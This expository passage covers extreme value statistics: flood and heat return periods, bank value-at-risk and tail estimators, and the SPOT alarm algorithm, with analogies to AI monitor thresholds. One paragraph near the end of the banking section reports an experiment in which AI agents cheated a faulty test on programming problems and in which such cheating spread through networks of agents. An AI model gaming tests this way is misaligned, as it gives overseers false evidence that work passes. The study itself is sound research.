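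A single exceedance level has two weaknesses as a standard. A dike can fail while the water is still below its crest, for instance when seepage carries away the sand beneath it, and the level does not reflect what a flood would destroy. Eijgenraam, in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, found a related fault in van Dantzig's solution, which returns to the same flood probability after every round of dike building. In a growing economy, the expected yearly loss should stay within fixed bounds, so the flood probability has to fall as the land behind the dike becomes more valuable.

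Since 2017 Dutch law has set a maximum yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of dike, whatever the cause of failure. For most stretches this maximum is between one in 300 and one in 100,000. The standards are based on the rule that nobody living behind a dike should have more than a one in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood, and they are stricter where a flood would kill many people or do great economic damage.

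The change requires extrapolating further. De Valk and van den Brink (2023), in *Comparison of tail models and data for extreme value analysis*, note that safety assessments in some places must now use tide records of 70 to 140 years to estimate sea levels for return periods of up to a few million years. The Dutch weather service and the research institute Deltares are therefore turning to large sets of storms simulated by weather models. These sets contain far more extremes than the tide records, provided that the models produce the worst storms about as often as the real atmosphere does.

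## Rain in Venezuela in 1999 and heat in North America in 2021

Nobody can check an estimate of a 10,000-year flood within a lifetime. But occasionally an event occurs that was nearly impossible according to the usual estimates, and statisticians can examine the earlier record to see what a careful analyst could have said the day before. They have done this for a day of rain in Venezuela in December 1999 and a heatwave in western North America in June 2021.

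### The rain at Maiquetía

On 15 December 1999, during a run of wet days, 410 mm of rain fell on Maiquetía airport, on the Venezuelan coast. The floods and landslides that followed devastated the state of Vargas. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, report that the day's rain was almost three times the previous record. The largest annual maximum from 1951 to 1998 must therefore have been roughly 140 to 150 mm. Simple extreme value methods had given no particular cause for concern.

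Those methods fit the limit distribution from the theorem on maxima to the largest daily total of each year. Replacing x in the formula with (z − μ)/σ, where μ is a location and σ a scale, gives the generalized extreme value distribution. With ξ fixed at 0 it becomes the Gumbel distribution, which hydrologists have long used by default. *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) restates and extends the 2003 analysis. The table gives the paper's return periods for 410 mm, in years, from data that leave out the 1999 storm.

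| Model | Best-fitting parameters | Bayesian predictive distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (ξ = 0), annual maxima | 17,600,000 | 2,170,000 |
| Free ξ, annual maxima | 4,280 | 660 |
| Free ξ, daily rain | – | 260 |
| Free ξ, daily rain, two seasons | – | 130 |

The return period drops most when ξ is estimated instead of fixed at 0. For rare levels, the Gumbel return period is about e^((z − μ)/σ), so a return period of 17.6 million years puts 410 mm about 16.7 scale units above the location parameter. For other shapes, the return period is about (1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ)^(1/ξ). With μ and σ unchanged, raising ξ from 0 to 0.15 cuts the return period to about 4,300 years. The value 0.15 is only an illustration, since a real refit also changes μ and σ, but it shows that a small change in shape can shorten the return period by a factor of about 4,000.

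A few decades of annual maxima cannot rule out a change of that size. From 35 years of rain at San Juan, Puerto Rico, Sisson and colleagues estimated ξ at 0.24 with a standard error of 0.20. Fixing ξ at 0 did little harm at the Hook of Holland, where the estimate was close to 0 even when ξ was left free. At Maiquetía, nobody had checked this assumption, and nearly the whole answer depended on it.

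### Averaging over the shapes the record allows

The figure of 4,280 years still comes from a single curve, the one that fits best. A Bayesian analyst instead starts from a prior distribution for μ, σ and ξ and uses the record to work out how plausible each combination is. The predictive probability of passing a level z is the average over all of them:

P(annual maximum > z, given the record) = ∫ P(annual maximum > z, given μ, σ, ξ) × f(μ, σ, ξ, given the record) dμ dσ dξ

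The predictive return period is one divided by this probability. It is usually shorter than the best-fit return period because it is based on an average of probabilities, and heavy tails contribute most of that average. Suppose that μ and σ are as before and that, given the record, ξ values of 0, 0.15 and 0.3 are equally plausible. The corresponding return periods are 17.6 million, about 4,300 and about 390 years. The average yearly probability is about one in 1,080, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from ξ = 0.3.

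The Bayesian version of the Gumbel fit still gives a return period of two million years, because it averages only curves with ξ = 0, and the right answer isn't among them.

Daily readings were available from 1961, so Coles and Pericchi also used more of the record by including every day above a base threshold. They then allowed for two seasons with different tails and estimated from the data when each began. This reduced the return period to 130 years, or about a one-in-three chance of such a day within fifty years. Coles, Pericchi and Sisson (2003), in *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling*, repeated the analysis for rain accumulated over several days and reached broadly similar conclusions.

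The analysis may have benefited from hindsight, since the three statisticians knew which storm they had to account for and every change they made shortened the return period. Sisson and colleagues tested the most questionable choice, the two seasons, by treating the number of seasons as unknown. Their prior gave one season and two seasons the same probability, 37%. The record without the 1999 storm raised the probability of two seasons to 87% and lowered that of one season to almost zero. Averaging over the possible numbers of seasons still gave a return period of 130 years. The region does have a wet and a dry season, and leaving ξ free was not a new idea. A careful analyst in 1998 could reasonably have said that 400 mm was unlikely in any given year but a real possibility within the lifetime of a building.

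The method's drawback is clearest at San Juan. For the one-day rainfall expected there once in 1,000 years, the Gumbel fit gives 312 mm, the best fit with free ξ gives 609 mm, and the predictive distribution gives 1,404 mm. Hydrologists told Sisson and colleagues that such amounts were physically unrealistic. A flat prior leaves some weight on very heavy tails, which determine the estimates far beyond the record. Overestimating is the safer error for a dike, but an alarm threshold fitted to harmless scores can miss failures if it is set too high.

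Even good statistics depend on instruments that keep working during extreme events. One extreme rainfall in the Venezuelan record broke the measuring equipment, so the next day's extreme rain went unrecorded. A monitor that crashes under unusual load would lose its highest scores in the same way.

### A heatwave above the fitted limit

In the last days of June 2021, temperatures rose far above 40 °C in Oregon, Washington and British Columbia. The village of Lytton set a Canadian record of 49.6 °C. Officials estimated 619 heat-related deaths in British Columbia, 196 in Washington and 100 in Oregon.

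Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, averaged daily maximum temperatures over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, and took the highest value of each year. The highest of these annual values before 2021 was 34.0 °C, and the 2021 value was 39.7 °C.

For annual temperature maxima, the fitted ξ is often negative, which puts the end of the tail at

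upper limit = μ + σ/|ξ|

Philip and colleagues let μ rise with global temperature and fitted the distribution to the years up to 2020. They estimated a shape parameter of about −0.4 and, for the climate of 2021, an upper limit of 35.5 ± 1.3 °C. The heatwave exceeded this limit by 4.2 °C. The distribution fitted the earlier years very well, so checking the quality of the fit would not have revealed the problem.

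The limit is sensitive because ξ is in the denominator. If the scale is 1.6 °C, a shape of −0.4 puts the limit 4 °C above μ, and a shape of −0.2 puts it 8 °C above. When Philip and colleagues refitted the data up to 2020 and allowed only limits above 39.7 °C, the shape came out at about −0.2. The fit to the earlier years was noticeably worse, and the return period was at least 10,000 years. When they added the 2021 value to the data, the return period came out at about 1,000 years, with a lower bound of 100. They found none of these fits fully satisfying and used 1,000 years as a working figure. They also fitted single stations with 2021 included:

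| Station | Record begins | Previous record (°C) | June 2021 (°C) | Return period in years (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland airport | 1938 | 41.7 | 46.7 | 700 (70) |
| Seattle–Tacoma airport | 1948 | 39.4 | 42.2 | 300 (40) |
| New Westminster, near Vancouver | 1875 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 1,000 (70) |

These estimates were made after the event. An analyst who had only the area's annual maxima up to 2020 and trusted the best fit would have called 39.7 °C impossible. However, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explaining the unexplainable* that forecast centres predicted the extraordinary temperatures several days ahead. The forecasters had physical models and that week's observations of the atmosphere, so they did not need to extrapolate from past summers.

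### Why the limit was too low

The short observational record may be part of the problem. Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023), in *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records*, tested the usual method in climate models, where combining many runs gives a nearly exact answer. They pooled 84 runs of one model and 90 of another to find each model's 100-year temperature, then fitted the distribution to 71 years of a single run at a time. Zeder (2023), in *The Effect of a Short Observational Record*, reports that these short fits generally underestimated high return levels and overestimated the return periods of rare heat. The bias disappears in larger samples, and Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023), in *Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events?*, found that Bayesian estimation removes part of it. The test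 used 100-year temperatures, so it supports the direction of the error in 2021 but can't show that a short record alone would produce an error of 4 °C.

Philip and colleagues estimate that human influence made the heatwave about 2 °C hotter and at least 150 times more likely. But climate change is a weaker explanation than these figures suggest, because their limit of 35.5 °C already allowed for warming, with local heat extremes rising about twice as fast as the global average. Warming could explain the remaining gap only if it raised the worst heat faster than ordinary yearly maxima. Dry soil could have this effect, because less water evaporates to cool the ground. The preceding months were dry, but not extremely dry. Warming also adds to the problem of short records. Zeder found that the bias had grown in recent decades, as the climate signal became pronounced.

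The heatwave may also have come from a rare mechanism with no examples in the record. Zhang and colleagues describe an unusual sequence in which moisture condensing over the Pacific warmed the air some days earlier, and the air warmed further as it sank over land. They also cite a test of fit that gave good results on the older station data but poor results at many stations once 2021 was included. This is weak evidence for a separate mechanism, because adding a value chosen for being extreme tends to worsen any fit. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) offers evidence against a separate mechanism, noting that past heatwaves had similar ingredients and that June 2021 stood out for the strength of several of them, including record temperatures in the middle of the atmosphere. Philip and colleagues found that about 1% of June and July days in earlier years had a closely similar pressure pattern.

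Whether the 2021 heatwave was simply bad luck depends on how rare such heat is in any one area. The heatwave covered about 1.5% of the world's land, which has room for some 60 areas of that size. If each has a heatwave like this once in 1,000 years, one should occur somewhere about every 15 years, and people will naturally study the place where it does. But the 1,000-year figure came from a fit that included the heatwave. Zhang and colleagues cite a climate-model study in which departures this large had return periods of about 100,000 years, and at that rate one would occur somewhere about every 1,700 years. Leaving the heatwave out of the fit is not neutral either, since analysts would be dropping the largest value because it was the largest. Zeder and colleagues found biased estimates with either approach.

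Most plausibly, familiar processes combined at unusual strength, and about 70 annual maxima were too few to show how extreme the result could be, though one event can't settle this. Whatever the explanation, an analyst in early June 2021 should not have treated a fitted limit as a physical one. A predictive distribution would have put some weight on shapes with higher limits or no limit, giving 39.7 °C a small probability instead of zero. Likewise, the zero failure probability that the company's formula gave for ξ = −0.2 was only as reliable as the estimate of ξ.

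### Borrowing extremes from similar places

Using hundreds of stations in a region gives hundreds of yearly maxima instead of one. Zhang and colleagues took summer maxima from 1950 to 2020 at 438 stations in the American part of the region, and counted how many stations exceeded their fitted upper limits in 2021. Each row of the table extends the model in the row above.

| Model | Stations above their fitted limit in 2021 |
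|---|---|
| Each station alone, with greenhouse gases | 38% |
| Adds drought, El Niño and urban growth | 28% |
| Makes the parameters vary smoothly between sites | 10.3% |
| Allows for heatwaves that hit many stations at once | 3.4% |

Smoothing brought the biggest improvement. A single station's estimate of ξ is mostly noise, and smoothing pulls it towards the values at places with similar terrain and climate. The last row corrects for the dependence between stations recording the same heatwave. The result is not quite a forecast, because Zhang and colleagues designed the model after the event and computed the limits with the drought index for the whole summer of 2021, which was not yet available in June.

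*Megafloods in Europe can be anticipated from observations in hydrologically similar catchments* (Bertola, Blöschl and colleagues, 2023) pooled annual peak flows from 8,023 gauges across Europe, with 51 years of data on average. It identified 510 floods after 1999 that would have surprised anyone who knew only the local record. Each was an extreme outlier, broke the local record, and had a fitted return period at least three times that of the second-largest flood.

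For each of these megafloods, Bertola and colleagues used only records up to the year before it and looked for similar catchments, which are the areas that drain to a gauge. Similar catchments had to be in the same climate region, out of five, and close in area, in average annual flood per square kilometre, and in how much the annual floods varied relative to that average. They left outliers out of these comparisons because a forecaster usually has only ordinary floods to work from. They then plotted the largest known flood of each similar catchment against its area and drew a line, called an envelope curve, just high enough that no flood was above it.

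In July 2021 the river Ahr in Germany peaked at 0.80 cubic metres per second per square kilometre of catchment. The envelope from 590 similar catchments, whose most extreme floods included some in Romania and Bulgaria, was 1.57. Across Europe, 95.5% of the megafloods, all but about 23, were below their envelopes.

The percentage alone doesn't show that the envelopes are accurate, because every flood would fall below a high enough line. Fewer than a tenth of the megafloods came near their envelopes, with flows between 75% and 150% of the predicted value. When Bertola and colleagues loosened their definition of similar catchments, the groups grew and a larger share of megafloods fell below the line. They consider the envelope values too high for designing most flood defences, but recommend them for emergency planning and for testing the safety of very large dams.

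An envelope has no return period either. It is similar to setting the alarm threshold at the largest score recorded across many sites, and it can only rise as gauges and years accumulate. At the average record length, 590 gauges together have about 30,000 years of readings, but one storm can flood many rivers, so there is much less independent evidence.

Pooling in this way replaces an assumption about the shape of the tail with the assumption that catchments with similar ordinary floods will have similar extraordinary ones. Bertola and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt this, saying that the processes behind extreme floods tend to differ from those behind frequent ones. In its favour, the largest floods in the similar catchments generally came at the same times of year as the megafloods, which suggests common causes. Changing the weight of each similarity measure also made little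 difference, and the method did nearly as well on two separate thirty-year periods, with 92% and 93.7% below the line. But the method works only if the rare event has already happened somewhere in the pool. However many sites are pooled, the estimate leaves out any kind of failure that none of them has recorded, like one missing from a language model's test set.

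## Limits on trading losses at banks

Flood records gain only one annual maximum a year, so hydrologists can rarely test a threshold properly. A bank calculates its trading profit or loss every evening, so it can set a limit for the next day, check whether the loss exceeds it, and repeat this thousands of times. As a result, some of the most thorough tests of extreme value methods come from banking. Traders also react to limits, unlike the sea, which raises an objection to these methods that flood engineers never had to face.

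### Value at risk and expected shortfall

A bank's value at risk is the loss that the bank should have only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. At the 99% level over one day, losses should exceed it on one trading day in 100, or about 2.5 days a year. It is an alarm threshold, and the day's loss is the alarm score. According to *Model Risk of Risk Models*, market-risk rules have used the 99% level since 1996. McNeil and Frey explain in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series* (1999) that a bank's capital had to cover its trading losses over ten days in 99% of cases, while most firms used one day and 95% for their internal controls.

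Value at risk leaves open how bad the worst 1% of days are. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the days that pass the limit. If losses above a base threshold u follow the generalized Pareto distribution and ξ is below 1, the mean-excess formula that hydrologists use gives

expected shortfall = value at risk + (σ + ξ(value at risk − u))/(1 − ξ)

Expected shortfall at the 99% level is 1.42 times value at risk with a heavy tail that McNeil and Frey fitted to US stock losses, compared with 1.15 times for a normal distribution.

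Value at risk and the average loss beyond it can rank the same portfolios in opposite orders. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) gives an example with 100 bonds of 100 dollars each. Every bond has an independent 1% chance of losing its full value and otherwise earns 2 dollars. An investor who buys one of each has a 95% value at risk of 106 dollars. An investor who puts all 10,000 dollars into a single bond earns 200 dollars with probability 99%, so the 95% value at risk is a gain of 200 dollars. By this measure the single bond looks safer. But the average loss beyond the value at risk is about 230 dollars for the mixed portfolio and 10,000 dollars for the single bond, which is a more sensible ranking.

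After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed replacing 99% value at risk with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level. The two are almost equal for a normal distribution, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, but with McNeil and Frey's heavy tail they are 2.93 and 3.14.

### The Hill estimator

Both measures depend on the shape parameter ξ. For heavy tails, the most popular way to estimate it is a formula that Bruce Hill published in 1975. Sort the losses from the largest down, X₁ ≥ X₂ ≥ …, choose a number k, and average the logarithms of the k largest relative to the next one:

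ξ̂ = (1/k) × [ln(X₁/Xₖ₊₁) + ln(X₂/Xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(Xₖ/Xₖ₊₁)]

The estimated tail index is 1/ξ̂, where ξ̂ is the average of the logarithms of the losses above the base threshold, each divided by that threshold before taking the logarithm. This formula works because, when the probability of a loss above x is exactly proportional to x^(−1/ξ), these logarithms have an exponential distribution with mean ξ, and their average is the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ.

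Suppose a bank's six worst losses in 1,000 days are 4.0%, 3.0%, 2.6%, 2.3%, 2.1% and 2.0% of its portfolio. With k = 5, the ratios to the sixth loss are 2, 1.5, 1.3, 1.15 and 1.05, and their logarithms are 0.69, 0.41, 0.26, 0.14 and 0.05. The average is 0.31, which makes the tail index 3.2. The loss that the bank should exceed with probability q is

threshold = Xₖ₊₁ × (k/(nq))^ξ̂

The estimated loss is 2.0 × 5^0.31, or 3.3%, for one day in 1,000 and 2.0 × 50^0.31, or 6.7%, for one day in 10,000. The standard error of ξ̂ is about ξ̂/√k, which is 0.14 here. Across the 95% interval for ξ, the one-in-10,000 loss ranges from 2.3% to about 19%.

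The formula needs data with a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every loss in the example would leave the gaps between the losses unchanged but reduce ξ̂ from 0.31 to 0.06. This matters for alarm scores because the zero of a monitor's score is often arbitrary, whereas a loss of zero means that the bank lost no money.

The formula also cannot detect a light tail, because every logarithm in the sum is positive. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) demonstrates this with lognormal data, for which the true ξ is zero but the estimate stays positive. Exponential scores also have a true ξ of zero, yet the top 10% give a ξ̂ of about 0.32 on average and the top 1% about 0.18. The larger figure implies a tail index near 3, although an exponential tail has no finite index. *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) therefore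 warns against using Hill estimates to establish that a tail is heavy.

### How many losses to use

Choosing k amounts to choosing the base threshold, with the same trade-off between bias and variance. Analysts plot the estimate against k in a Hill plot and look for a level stretch between the noise at small k and the drift at large k. A logarithmic scale spreads out the small values of k, where the estimate uses only the most extreme losses.

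*Tail Index Estimation* (Danielsson, Ergun and colleagues, 2019) compared five rules for choosing k, using the daily returns of 17,918 US stocks between 1925 and 2015. The last column of the table shows what each rule's average tail index would imply for a bank that moved its limit from a one-in-100 loss to a one-in-10,000 loss.

| Rule for choosing k | Average k | Average tail index of losses | The limit grows by a factor of |
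|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum error in the fitted losses | 93 | 3.40 | 3.9 |
| First level stretch of the Hill plot | 44 | 3.19 | 4.2 |
| Largest 5% | 185 | 2.70 | 5.5 |
| Drees and Kaufmann's sequential rule | 307 | 2.41 | 6.8 |
| Double bootstrap | 453 | 1.98 | 10.2 |

The tail index in the bottom row is below 2, which would mean that a typical stock's returns have infinite variance. In simulations, the rules in the top two rows came closer to the best k. For 10,000 draws from a Student's t distribution with a tail index of 4, the theoretical best k is 78. On average, the level-stretch rule gave 51 and the maximum-error rule 228, while the sequential rule and the double bootstrap gave 755 and 860, although both are proven to work in very large samples. A tail index slightly above 3 is therefore the most believable estimate for losses on single stocks. Gains had somewhat heavier tails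 under every rule.

The choice of tail cutoff can change a scientific result as well as a loss limit. Danielsson and colleagues reran a published analysis by Kelly and Jiang, who had used the tail index of all US stocks to predict the market. The index explained 20% of the variation in three-year market returns when it was estimated from the largest 5% of returns, but almost none when the maximum-error rule set the cutoff. In the simulations, every rule made large errors beyond the 99.5% level.

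### Estimators that allow any shape

James Pickands proposed an estimator in 1975 that compares the spacing of losses at three depths:

ξ̂ = ln((Xₖ − X₂ₖ)/(X₂ₖ − X₄ₖ))/ln 2

A heavy tail stretches the upper gap relative to the lower one. The estimate can have either sign and does not change when the analyst adds a constant to every score, but it fluctuates a lot because it uses only three of the observations. Gardes and Girard, in *A Pickands type estimator of the extreme value index*, also describe the moment estimator, with which Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan adapted Hill's formula to tails of any shape. It combines Hill's average H with the average M of the squared logarithms:

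ξ̂ = H + 1 − 1/(2(1 − H²/M))

For the bank's five losses, H is 0.31 and M is 0.147, which gives a moment estimate of −0.13. Hill's formula gave a heavy tail for the same losses, but they are also compatible with a tail that ends at some maximum loss, so five losses are too few to determine the tail's shape.

Maximum likelihood fits the scale and shape of the generalized Pareto distribution together, and it also allows the shape ξ to have any sign. Its standard error is larger than that of Hill's estimator, (1 + ξ)/√k compared with ξ/√k. With k = 100 exceedances and ξ = 0.3, these are 0.13 and 0.03. *Second-order refined peaks-over-threshold modelling for heavy-tailed distributions* (2009) confirms that Hill's estimator has lower variance, but finds that it generally keeps a bias that the maximum-likelihood fit avoids in the paper's main examples.

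The low variance helps less in setting a limit than in estimating ξ. McNeil and Frey simulated samples of 1,000 from a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution. Hill's formula gave the best estimates of ξ, but its estimates of the 99% level quickly got worse once k passed about 70. The generalized Pareto fit had nearly the same error for any k above about 50, and it was more accurate than Hill's formula at rarer levels. An operator who cannot inspect every fit by eye is better off with the generalized Pareto fit, because its accuracy depends less on the choice of k.

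### Large losses come in clusters

All these estimators assume independent observations, but market losses cluster. Christoffersen, Diebold and Schuermann (1998), in *Horizon Problems and Extreme Events in Financial Risk Management*, drew a fixed band of two standard deviations around the returns of a Dow Jones stock index from 1974 to 1998 and recorded when returns fell outside it. These events clearly clustered for returns over periods of up to a week, but the clustering had disappeared for periods longer than three weeks.

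Statisticians describe clustering at high levels with the extremal index θ, a number from 0 to 1. If F(z) is the probability that one observation is at most z, the largest of n dependent observations satisfies

P(maximum ≤ z) ≈ F(z)^(nθ)

Independent data have θ = 1. When θ is smaller, 1/θ is the average number of exceedances in a cluster. For example, if each day's score is the larger of two independent draws, one made that day and one the day before, every extreme draw appears on two days running, so θ is 1/2.

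Suppose losses exceed a threshold on one day in 10,000 on average, and θ is 1/4. The average number of breaches is the same as if they were independent, but they arrive in clusters of about four, with one cluster every 40,000 days on average. The chance of at least one breach in 10,000 days is therefore 22% instead of 63%, and a bank that has one should prepare for more that week. To estimate θ, analysts usually choose how many quiet days must separate two clusters, then divide the number of clusters by the number of breaches. Forty breaches in ten clusters give an estimate of 1/4, but choosing a different separation could change it.

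When exceedances cluster, the record also contains less information than it would if the same number were independent. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) point out that a generalized Pareto fit which treats dependent excesses as independent can still be expected to approach the right parameters. But its usual standard errors are too small, because forty losses from ten bad weeks are closer to ten independent observations than to forty.

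### Fitting the tail after removing volatility

McNeil and Frey deal with clustering by removing its main cause, the slow change in volatility, before they fit the tail. They write the loss on day t as

xₜ = mₜ + sₜzₜ

where mₜ is the expected loss, sₜ is the day's volatility and zₜ is a residual, the part of the loss that the model could not foresee. Volatility follows a GARCH model, in which a large surprise today raises the volatility for tomorrow:

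sₜ₊₁² = a + b(xₜ − mₜ)² + c·sₜ²

In the first step, they fit this model to the last 1,000 days and divide each day's surprise by that day's volatility to get a residual. The residuals should be roughly independent and have the same distribution on calm and turbulent days. In the second step, they fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the 100 largest residuals and use it to find the level z that a residual exceeds with the desired probability. Tomorrow's limit is mₜ₊₁ + sₜ₊₁z.

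For 1,000 days of the S&P index that included the crash of October 1987, the fitted shape parameter was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.12. The 99th percentile of the residuals was 2.93, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. With the expected loss near zero, the bank's limit would be about 2.3% on a calm day with 0.8% volatility and about 8.8% on a day with 3% volatility.

The method was designed for levels like 99%, where the uncertainty in ξ is tolerable. Across the 95% interval for ξ, with the scale held fixed, the 99% residual ranges from 2.5 to 3.6. For the residual exceeded on one day in 10,000, the best estimate is 10.6 and the range is about 5 to 30.

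McNeil and Frey tested the method on five long series. They used the preceding 1,000 days to set each day's limit, then counted the breaches. The table gives the counts at the 99.5% level.

| Series | Days | Expected | Two-step method | GARCH, normal residuals | GARCH, Student's t residuals | Tail fit without volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P index | 7,414 | 37 | 43 | 63 | 45 | 50 |
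| DAX index | 5,146 | 26 | 24 | 44 | 32 | 36 |
| BMW shares | 5,146 | 26 | 29 | 57 | 18 | 31 |
| Dollar–pound rate | 3,274 | 16 | 21 | 41 | 21 | 21 |
| Gold | 3,413 | 17 | 18 | 33 | 20 | 11 |

At the 99% level for the S&P index, the expected number of breaches was 74. The two-step method had 73, and the model with normal residuals had 104. Across five series and three levels, a statistical test rejected the normal model in 11 of 15 cases and never rejected the two-step method or the model with Student's t residuals. At the 99.5% level, the Student's t model had 136 breaches in total and the two-step method had 135. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing for heavy tails at all. The generalized Pareto fit also treats losses and gains separately, which helps when one tail is heavier than the other.

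The fit without volatility had an acceptable total number of breaches in most cases, but they came several in a row during turbulent periods. An operator who looked only at the yearly count would not notice that the alarm was failing during those periods.

Expected shortfall was harder to estimate. McNeil and Frey checked whether losses beyond the limit were larger on average than each model had estimated. The normal model failed this test in every case, and the two-step method failed in 4 of 15.

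Extending a one-day limit to the ten days in the banking rules adds another weak step. The usual shortcut is to multiply the one-day limit by √10, which assumes independent, normally distributed returns with constant volatility. Daníelsson argues that if the one-day limit is 1 million, a ten-day limit of 1.5 million is as plausible as one of 6 million. McNeil and Frey instead simulated ten-day paths from their fitted model, which outperformed the shortcut.

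### What a count of breaches can verify

Daníelsson ran a broader test, with less favorable results, on forecasts for the 1990s. It covered stocks, bonds, currencies and commodities, with about 2,500 daily forecasts for each series. Daníelsson divided the actual number of breaches at the 99% level by the expected number and regarded ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 as good. The published results cover six series, each with three lengths of data. Extreme value theory had good ratios in 5 of these 18 cases, Student's t GARCH in 5, plain counting of past losses in 6, and normal GARCH in 2. At the 99.9% level, extreme value theory did best.

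These results are poor, but the standard is strict, because with 25 expected breaches a perfect model would fall outside the range by chance more than a quarter of the time. The test also used a version of extreme value theory that did not adjust for volatility, so it does not count against the two-step method. Danielsson (2008) reached a similar conclusion after the crisis had begun, finding that the common models gave very inconsistent forecasts and were useful for frequent small losses but not for events that threaten the whole system.

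Bank supervisors have far less data than either of these tests used. Under the 1996 rules, they count how many times a bank's losses exceed its model's 99% limit over 250 trading days. A correct model should average 2.5 of these breaches. Up to four put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, where its capital requirement usually rises, and ten or more in a red zone, where supervisors presume that the model is wrong. A correct model has five or more breaches in about 11% of years. If a model's limit is so low that losses exceed it twice as often as they should, the bank is still in the green zone in about 44% of years.

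Counting breaches is almost useless for checking a one-in-10,000 limit. A correct limit has a 97.5% chance of no breaches in 250 days, and a limit that losses exceed ten times too often still has a 78% chance. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than one in 10,000 takes 30,000 days without a breach, or 120 years. Even a correct limit would pass this test only 5% of the time, because three breaches are expected over that period. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 is more feasible and takes 3,000 such days, or 12 years. McNeil and Frey's five series contain about 24,000 days in total, in which a correct one-in-10,000 limit would be expected to have two or three breaches.

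Diebold, Schuermann and Stroughair (1998), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities in the Use of Extreme Value Theory*, thought the enthusiasm for these methods was partly justified and partly exaggerated. Christoffersen and colleagues, who draw on that work, illustrate the main doubt with a loss that occurs once in a hundred years. The relevant sample size for estimating such a loss is closer to the number of separate hundred-year periods in the data than to the number of days, and few markets have records covering even one such period.

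The objection goes too far if taken literally. If daily residuals really are independent and share one distribution, a thousand exceedances provide a good deal of information about the tail, even if they come from only a few years. But the objection is right about slow changes such as new regulations, currencies or kinds of trader, because thousands of days from one era provide little information about the next. Christoffersen and colleagues still consider extreme value theory useful for drawing smooth, well-founded curves through the extreme observations, but advise against using it for more than that.

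### When traders react to the limit

A different objection would hold even with unlimited data. Daníelsson argues that risk managers wrongly assume their forecasts don't affect markets, just as weather forecasts don't affect the weather. In calm times some traders buy while others sell, and their actions roughly cancel. When losses mount, measured risk rises at many banks at once. Banks with similar models then reach their limits at the same time and sell the same assets, which pushes prices down further and drives away buyers. The limits therefore help create a tail of extreme losses that does not appear in records from calm years.

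Daníelsson points to the crash of October 1987, when many institutions followed the same automatic rules for selling as prices fell, and to the Russian crisis of 1998, when the volatility of some assets more than doubled and pushed many banks over their risk limits. In 1974 the economist Charles Goodhart stated the general principle, now called Goodhart's law, that a statistical relationship breaks down once people use it for policy.

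The mechanism is convincing, but two crises cannot show how large the effect is. Daníelsson accepts that most banks would sensibly cut their positions after a shock even without a rule requiring it, and that regulation played no direct part in the 1987 crash. The dispute is over how much extra selling the limits cause.

A bank can also get around a limit when there is no crisis. Value at risk is a single point on the distribution of losses, so a bank can use options to move losses from just beyond that point to much further out, which lowers its reported risk while making its worst losses larger. Expected shortfall makes this harder because it averages all losses beyond that point.

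A related complaint is that limits which follow daily volatility change too much to be practical. Daníelsson gives an example from Hong Kong in 1997, where the market's 18% rebound after a crash contributed most to the rise in estimated risk, because the GARCH model treats gains and losses alike. McNeil and Frey reply that risk does vary with volatility and managers should know it, that a bank can reduce its positions when it cannot quickly raise capital, and that estimating risk is a separate problem from deciding how much capital the law should require.

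The last point is sound, but Daníelsson fears what happens when every bank follows the advice to reduce positions at the same time. *Value at Risk and Extreme Returns* notes that institutions often prefer limits that ignore daily volatility, so that their traders don't face frequent changes. Such limits should trigger fewer simultaneous sales, but banks would breach them repeatedly in turbulent weeks.

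Newer methods relax the assumption of a fixed tail. D'Innocenzo, Lucas and colleagues, in *Modeling extreme events*, let the parameters of the generalized Pareto distribution change over time, and Daouia, Hachem and Stupfler extend the theory of the Hill estimator to independent data that do not all share one distribution. Both methods help when the tail drifts, but they can't estimate how traders will respond to a limit that nobody has imposed yet, so a bank or regulator would also need a model of how traders behave.

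Failures of AI systems can cluster as well. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) built 12 networks of 256 AI agents and gave them programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The result is limited because the first cheat was artificial, every task was a programming problem, and all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the next problem. In Vaid's other experiments, one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. Still, where agents can read one another's work, one failure can set off many more, so a thousand clean runs by separate agents do not justify the 3/n bound for a thousand agents working together.

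## Automatic alarms on network traffic

A monitor on a busy network link can produce twenty alarm scores a second, whereas a bank has one trading result a day. Nobody can inspect a mean-excess plot each time the traffic changes, so the software has to choose the base threshold, fit the tail and update the alarm threshold automatically. The best-known algorithm for this is SPOT (streaming peaks over threshold), which Siffer and colleagues published in 2017. Its main setting is q, the intended false-alarm rate.

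### How SPOT sets and updates its threshold

SPOT starts with a batch of about 1,000 values, which needs no labels marking them as harmless or malicious. It sets the base threshold at the batch's 98% quantile, which leaves about 20 excesses, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to them by maximum likelihood. Scott Grimshaw's method reduces the search for σ and ξ to a search for one number, the ratio x = ξ/σ. For any candidate x, the best ξ is the average of ln(1 + x × excess), and σ is ξ/x. The peaks-over-threshold formula turns the fit into an alarm threshold for the chosen q.

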